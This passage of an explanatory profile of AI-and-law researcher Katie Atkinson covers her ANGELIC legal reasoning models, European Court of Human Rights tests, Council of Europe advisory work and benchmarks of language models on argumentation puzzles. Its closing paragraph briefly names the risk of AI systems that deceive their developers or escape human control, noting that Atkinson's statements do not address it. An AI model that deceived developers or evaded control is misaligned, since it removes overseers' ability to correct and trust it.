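Fletchers, a firm specialising in medical negligence, worked with Liverpool for three years on a "digital legal assistant" that partly automates the assessment of new claims. The university cites it as early evidence of successful deployment. If so, it went further than the Weightmans prototype had by the time of the journal paper. Fletchers then agreed to pay for a second project, lasting four years from November 2023. Legal Futures' *Law firm AI project could provide lawyers with file summaries* quotes Fletchers' chief executive as saying that the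 firm had "already shown that AI can be a force for good". The firm's willingness to pay for more work suggests that it found the first project useful, but doesn't show how accurate the assistant was or how much time it saved.

### The European Court of Human Rights

Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) modelled Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, and published figures for the model in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*. They built the tree from legal guides to the article instead of past judgments, so they could test it on decided cases.

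They tested the program on 40 cases, ten of which they had already used for an earlier version. The other 30 were new, and the court had found a violation in half of them. The program's outcome matched the court's in 29 of the new cases, and the one error came from a factor they had wrongly assigned to *Karanović v Bosnia and Herzegovina*. They reported 97% accuracy over all 40 cases.

This is a much better test than the 47 American and English cases, because Collenette and colleagues reported the score from the first run. They compared it with the 84% that an earlier machine-learning system scored on 80 Article 6 cases. However, the earlier system worked from the text of the cases, while the Liverpool program received factors that people had picked out by hand. Those people were reading judgments in which the court had already explained its decision, so the court and the readers had done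 much of the difficult work before the program started.

Collenette and colleagues also built a tool for checking whether an application to the court is admissible. The court rejects about 90% of applications as inadmissible, often for formal reasons such as missing a deadline, and it had a backlog of more than 60,000 applications in 2021. The user answers questions on a website, and the tool recommends whether to submit the application and explains why.

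Three human rights lawyers tried a first version of the tool, and 14 lawyers then tried the web version. Almost all of the 14 found it useful, and most thought it would save them time. Some wanted references to the leading cases, or a one- or two-page checklist instead of a series of questions. The surveys recorded the lawyers' opinions but did not measure the time saved or check the tool's recommendations against the court's decisions.

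### Can the method scale?

The main objection to this work is that hand-built models take too much skilled labour. Somebody has to build a tree for each area of law and identify the factors present in each new case. Atkinson accepts that assigning the factors is slow. In the human rights study, she and her co-authors write that the program's high accuracy "comes at the expense of speed of processing each individual case".

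ANGELIC makes the tree easier to build and maintain because each statement depends only on its children. A team can divide up the work, and a programmer can change one set of tests without rewriting the others. Atkinson and colleagues at Weightmans and a Swiss software company also tried Logiak, a system meant to let subject experts develop logic programs themselves. But each new area of law still adds work. The 37 statements in the Weightmans tree cover one kind of injury claim in one country.

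Machine learning could help with the second task, identifying the factors in each case. In *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2022) proposed a hybrid in which a machine-learning system assigns the factors and an ADF reasons from them to a decision. The explanation would still be in legal terms, and a lawyer could correct a wrong factor and run the case again. Machine learning alone has performed poorly on new cases in this field. For JURI Says, a system that predicts human rights judgments, the originally reported accuracy was 70–85%, but by July 2022 only 59% of its predictions for new cases had been correct.

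The hybrid can meet at most half of the objection, because people still have to build the tree. Its classifier also has to be very accurate. The Weightmans tree has 14 base-level factors. If a classifier were right about each one 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 14 right in only 49% of cases. Many errors would not change the outcome, but the mistake in *Karanović* shows that a single error can.

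Training the classifier creates more manual work. In *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon report two studies in which people labelled cases according to an ANGELIC model to provide training and test data. The labelling could save work later if the classifier handled thousands of cases under the same law. If a court changed the law, as the Supreme Court did in *Acevedo*, people would have to revise the tree and might have to relabel some cases.

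## What offices and honours has she held, and what has she said about AI?

Atkinson has been president of two associations for research in AI and law and co-edits the field's journal. She has also advised judges, the British legal technology sector and the Council of Europe. Her main public position has changed little since 2017. She wants AI that helps people make legal decisions and can justify its answers in legal terms, and she does not think generative AI alone is enough.

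### Conferences, associations and a journal

The two main conferences in AI and law are JURIX, held every year by the Foundation for Legal Knowledge-Based Systems, and ICAIL, held every two years by the International Association for AI and Law (IAAIL). Atkinson started by organising workshops on modelling legal cases, at JURIX in 2007 and ICAIL in 2009. She handled the local arrangements when Liverpool hosted JURIX in 2010. She was then programme chair of JURIX in Vienna in 2011 and of ICAIL in San Diego in 2015, according to her list of activities at the University of Liverpool. A programme chair oversees the review and selection of submitted papers.

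She was IAAIL's vice-president in 2014–2015 and its president in 2016–2017, when law firms were quickly adopting AI products. As president, she said the association was keen to reach practitioners and turn research results into useful tools.

She is now president of JURIX and co-editor-in-chief of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, according to her University of Liverpool profile, *Professor Katie Atkinson*. The journal published her 2016 paper on the ANGELIC method, and she edited a special issue of the journal before she became an editor there. She has also been an elected member of the steering committee of COMMA, the conference on computational argument that began in Liverpool.

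Atkinson also served on the computer science and informatics panel for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF). This national exercise grades research at British universities and helps decide how much public money they receive.

### Advising government and the public

LawtechUK, an initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice, supports companies that develop technology for legal work. It began in 2019, and Atkinson joined its panel in 2020. It runs free courses for founders, holds events around the country and publishes a tracker of several hundred British ventures. In her 2025 article for *Science in Parliament*, Atkinson called a national body of this kind a "vital asset". She did not mention in the article that she sits on LawtechUK's panel, so readers could have taken this for an outside opinion.

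She also contributed to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts. The Lord Chancellor appointed the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson to lead it in 2024. The review examined the backlog of criminal cases and finished in early 2026 with 180 recommendations. According to the University of Liverpool, some of these call for courts to make more use of AI, responsibly, for various tasks. Atkinson called the review "important and urgent" in the university's *Sir Brian Leveson to speak on government criminal courts review* (2026).

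Her list of media appearances includes two BBC Radio 4 programmes, *Analysis* in 2015 and *Law in Action* in 2016, and the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures of 2019, which discussed research on AI and law. She also introduced the opening keynote at the Royal Society's *AI and the Law* meeting in September 2025, according to the meeting's programme.

### The Council of Europe's advisory board

Atkinson joined a board of the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) to advise on AI. CEPEJ belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and still has Britain as a member. The Council's best-known institution is the European Court of Human Rights, whose cases Atkinson and her colleagues had modelled. The University of Liverpool's headline, *Professor Katie Atkinson joins EC board to advise on AI*, wrongly suggests that she went to work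 for the European Commission, the EU's executive.

On 25 March 2024, CEPEJ (2024) announced Atkinson's appointment to a board it had created two years earlier to follow the use of AI in courts and advise on its consequences for fundamental rights. She was one of five members, with a term covering 2024 and 2025.

One of the board's first jobs was to prepare trials of a 29-question questionnaire for checking whether an AI system complies with CEPEJ's ethical charter for AI in the courts. CEPEJ's *Assessing the potential impact of artificial intelligence systems on human rights* records that the new members took this up at their first meeting, on 13 May 2024. Courts in France, Italy, Spain and Estonia began the trials that September. CEPEJ had designed the questionnaire mainly for high-risk systems, but the courts generally used it on low-risk ones, such as software for transcribing hearings.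 The trials could therefore show whether courts find the questions usable, but not whether the questions would identify a dangerous system.

The board published its general views in January 2025 in CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Atkinson is one of five named authors. They recommended symbolic AI for standardised tasks, because its results can be explained, and language models for non-standard tasks where little is at stake. They also suggested hybrid systems that use each technique for the parts of a task it does best.

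The board thought that general-purpose language models could give lawyers and judges a first draft. The drafts often looked right and had fairly good sources, but the models generally misinterpreted those sources. For judges who wanted help with drafting, the board proposed a strict procedure:

1. The judge settles the essential elements of the decision.
2. The judge enters them in a template, and the system uses standard prompts.
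3. The system refuses to answer if anyone departs from the process.
4. Someone checks the draft against the judge's original points.

The board also raised the possibility of automating first decisions in some standardised disputes, where the facts are clear and the sums are small. People would keep the right to challenge such a decision and to ask for human intervention. This goes beyond the decision support that Atkinson described in 2017, but the board was only raising a question, and the document doesn't show which of the five authors wrote the passage.

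The board also drafted two surveys of the technology courts use, based on a public register that it checks. CEPEJ's *1st AIAB Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 125 tools at the end of 2024. The *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counted 176.

| | Tools listed by the end of 2024 | Tools added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 125 | 51 |
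| Decision support | 41 | 33 |
| Information and assistance | 17 | 25 |
| Predicting the outcome of cases | 3 | 2 |

A tool can belong to more than one category. The board linked the growth in decision support to language models that help with legal research and drafting. The totals are only a rough measure of use, because some countries list parts of one large system separately. Neither survey had any reports of a court system that decides cases without human supervision.

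It is unclear whether CEPEJ renewed Atkinson's term. The members for 2024–2025 drafted the second survey, which CEPEJ adopted in June 2026, after their term had ended. The board continues, and CEPEJ's *Terms of reference of the Working Group on cyberjustice and Artificial Intelligence* for 2026–2027 give it a part in a planned Observatory for AI in Justice, but name no members. On 2 December 2026, CEPEJ's page for the board still listed only the members for 2024–2025, including Atkinson.

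### Honours

Both of Atkinson's known prizes are for work with Bench-Capon. Their *Value based reasoning and the actions of others* was runner-up for best paper at the 2016 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in The Hague, according to the University of Liverpool's *ECAI paper award* (2016). In 2019 they won the technology prize at the Modern Law Awards, which are for the legal services industry.

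Her standing in AI and law is easier to see in the offices she has held than in prizes from ICAIL, the field's main conference. IAAIL's *ICAIL Best Paper Awards Winners* does not list her among the winners from 2015 to 2025.

### From decision support to combined methods

In 2017 a journalist asked Atkinson whether her models of argument would lead to a bot that could mediate or resolve disputes. In the short term, she expected them to support decisions "in collaboration with a human" and explain the outcome. In Artificial Lawyer's *Katie Atkinson, IAAIL President*, she suggested that lawyers could use them to predict the outcome of a case and find arguments that are easy to defeat, and that trainees could use them to record and compare past decisions. She also said that people still had to help extract legal knowledge from documents, and that automating more of this was one of the next steps.

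By 2024 many researchers were training systems to predict the outcome of a case directly from its text, without an explicit model of the law. In *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024), Santosh, Ashley, Atkinson and a fourth colleague asked whether more data was all that such systems needed. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that works with ordinary text.

Their answer was no. The hope had been that systems with better scores would also learn more law, which researchers could then extract as explanations. Santosh and colleagues reviewed the evidence, much of it from the European Court of Human Rights, and concluded that this had not happened:

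- When researchers extracted the passages that had most influenced a prediction, these matched the ones legal experts chose only moderately well at best.
- Some systems relied on superficial clues in the text.
- In a pilot study, people predicted outcomes no better when they could see which passages had influenced the system.

Santosh and colleagues also objected to the data, because most systems read the statement of facts in a finished judgment, and the court often writes that statement selectively to fit its decision. Accuracy fell when researchers instead used summaries that the court had prepared before the hearing. The same objection applies to the Liverpool group's test on the right to a fair trial.

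The review also argued that even a correct prediction is of limited use to lawyers on its own, because they need an argument that applies the law properly and would survive an appeal. The law also changes. After a court overturns a rule, a system has many examples of the old rule and few of the new one.

This is a strong case against treating prediction as legal reasoning, but a weaker one against language models, because most of the negative results came from older systems that could only sort cases into categories, and the language models in the review were early ones. Santosh and colleagues were more hopeful about newer language models, which they thought could help build models of the law and find the factors in a case. That would reduce the manual work that has limited symbolic systems, including Atkinson's.

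Atkinson made a similar argument in *Science in Parliament* in spring 2025. She wrote that chatbots such as ChatGPT "are not a panacea for undertaking complex legal tasks". She also acknowledged that symbolic methods "do not scale easily" because they need so much time from legal experts. She therefore favoured systems that use different techniques for different legal tasks, much as the CEPEJ board had recommended a few months earlier.

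She expected the next wave of AI to include agents that complete tasks for a user without a conversation at every step. She listed five things that it would require:

- aligning AI with human values
- protecting personal data when AI agents exchange it
- evaluating early pilots openly, so that people can learn from their advantages and drawbacks
- consulting on the rules for using data to train AI, and complying with them
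- training people who will start using AI at work

The first item raises a problem familiar from her doctoral work. People rank values differently, so a developer who wants to align AI with human values must decide whose ranking to use. The article does not discuss this problem or explain what alignment would involve.

### Do language models still struggle with legal argument?

Atkinson's warning about generative AI can be tested by checking whether language models can work out which arguments to accept, which is what her own field specialises in. This is a more useful test than whether some legal tasks need other tools, a claim that would be easy to defend.

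Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, tested this with puzzles about witnesses. The rule is to believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. In one puzzle, Alice says the train is late. Bob and Charlie both say Alice is lying, and Dan says Charlie is lying. Dan's testimony discredits Charlie, but nobody disputes Bob's testimony, so Alice should not be believed.

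A program generated the puzzles from Dung's argumentation frameworks, using 474 names and 90 statements, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Some puzzles were simple chains of up to 25 witnesses, each accusing the one before. Others had up to 15 witnesses and could have several chains leading to the first witness. Steging and colleagues tested seven models from 2024. The table gives the results for the two strongest standard models and for o1-preview, which OpenAI had designed for reasoning.

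| Model | Simple chains | Branching puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% of 2,500 | 52% of 2,538 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% of 2,500 | 87% of 2,540 |
| o1-preview | 100% of 75 | 92% of 262 hard ones |

The branching scores are worse than they look because the right answer was "no" in 91% of the full set, so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten both standard models. GPT-4o accepted more than half of the statements it should have rejected. In the puzzle about Alice, it followed the chain from Charlie to Dan and left out Bob. It got the same puzzle right when the witnesses appeared in a different order.

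The 262 hard puzzles were ones that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong, so o1-preview's scores are not directly comparable with theirs. In all 22 of its mistakes, o1-preview accepted a statement it should have rejected.

These results supported Atkinson's warning when she gave it, but they are now out of date because companies have since released much more capable models. The perfect score on simple chains shows how much training for reasoning had already helped. The puzzles also leave out most of what makes legal argument difficult, such as interpreting a statute or deciding whether a precedent applies.

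These puzzles do show why a combined system is attractive. The method Atkinson used in her thesis to decide which arguments to accept solves all of them, but it needs a list of arguments and the attacks between them. A language model could extract that list from the witnesses' words. A model that can write and run programs could also apply the method, which would make the distinction between generative AI and a combined system less clear.

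Other researchers are pursuing similar ideas. The best paper at ICAIL 2025, by Liuwen Yu, Davide Liga and Reka Markovich, was about putting symbolic constraints on language models so that people can understand and challenge decisions. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) deals with past cases that nobody has broken down into factors, and cites the argumentation schemes that Atkinson published with Prakken, Wyner and Bench-Capon in 2015. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) looks for legal factors inside language models.

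Her argument about explanations is less likely to go out of date than the puzzle scores. As Steging and colleagues point out, systems that learn from data can reach the right legal conclusion by the wrong reasoning. A court that has to justify its decisions needs to know whether this has happened, and it can't learn that from a high score.

Her call for open evaluation also still applies, since the CEPEJ board's second survey found that countries had no systematic way of measuring what AI was doing in their courts. According to the survey, AI was reportedly making legal work faster, but there was "no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate". Atkinson helped draft the survey, so it is further evidence of her views.

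Neither her statements nor the board's cover the risks of highly capable AI, such as systems that deceive their developers or escape human control. The board lists risks to the justice system, including invented laws, biased decisions and judges who trust software too readily. Its only comment on agents is that guidelines and regulations will need to take them into account. Atkinson comes closest to the subject when she puts alignment with human values first among her five needs, but she does not say what could happen if developers fail to achieve it.
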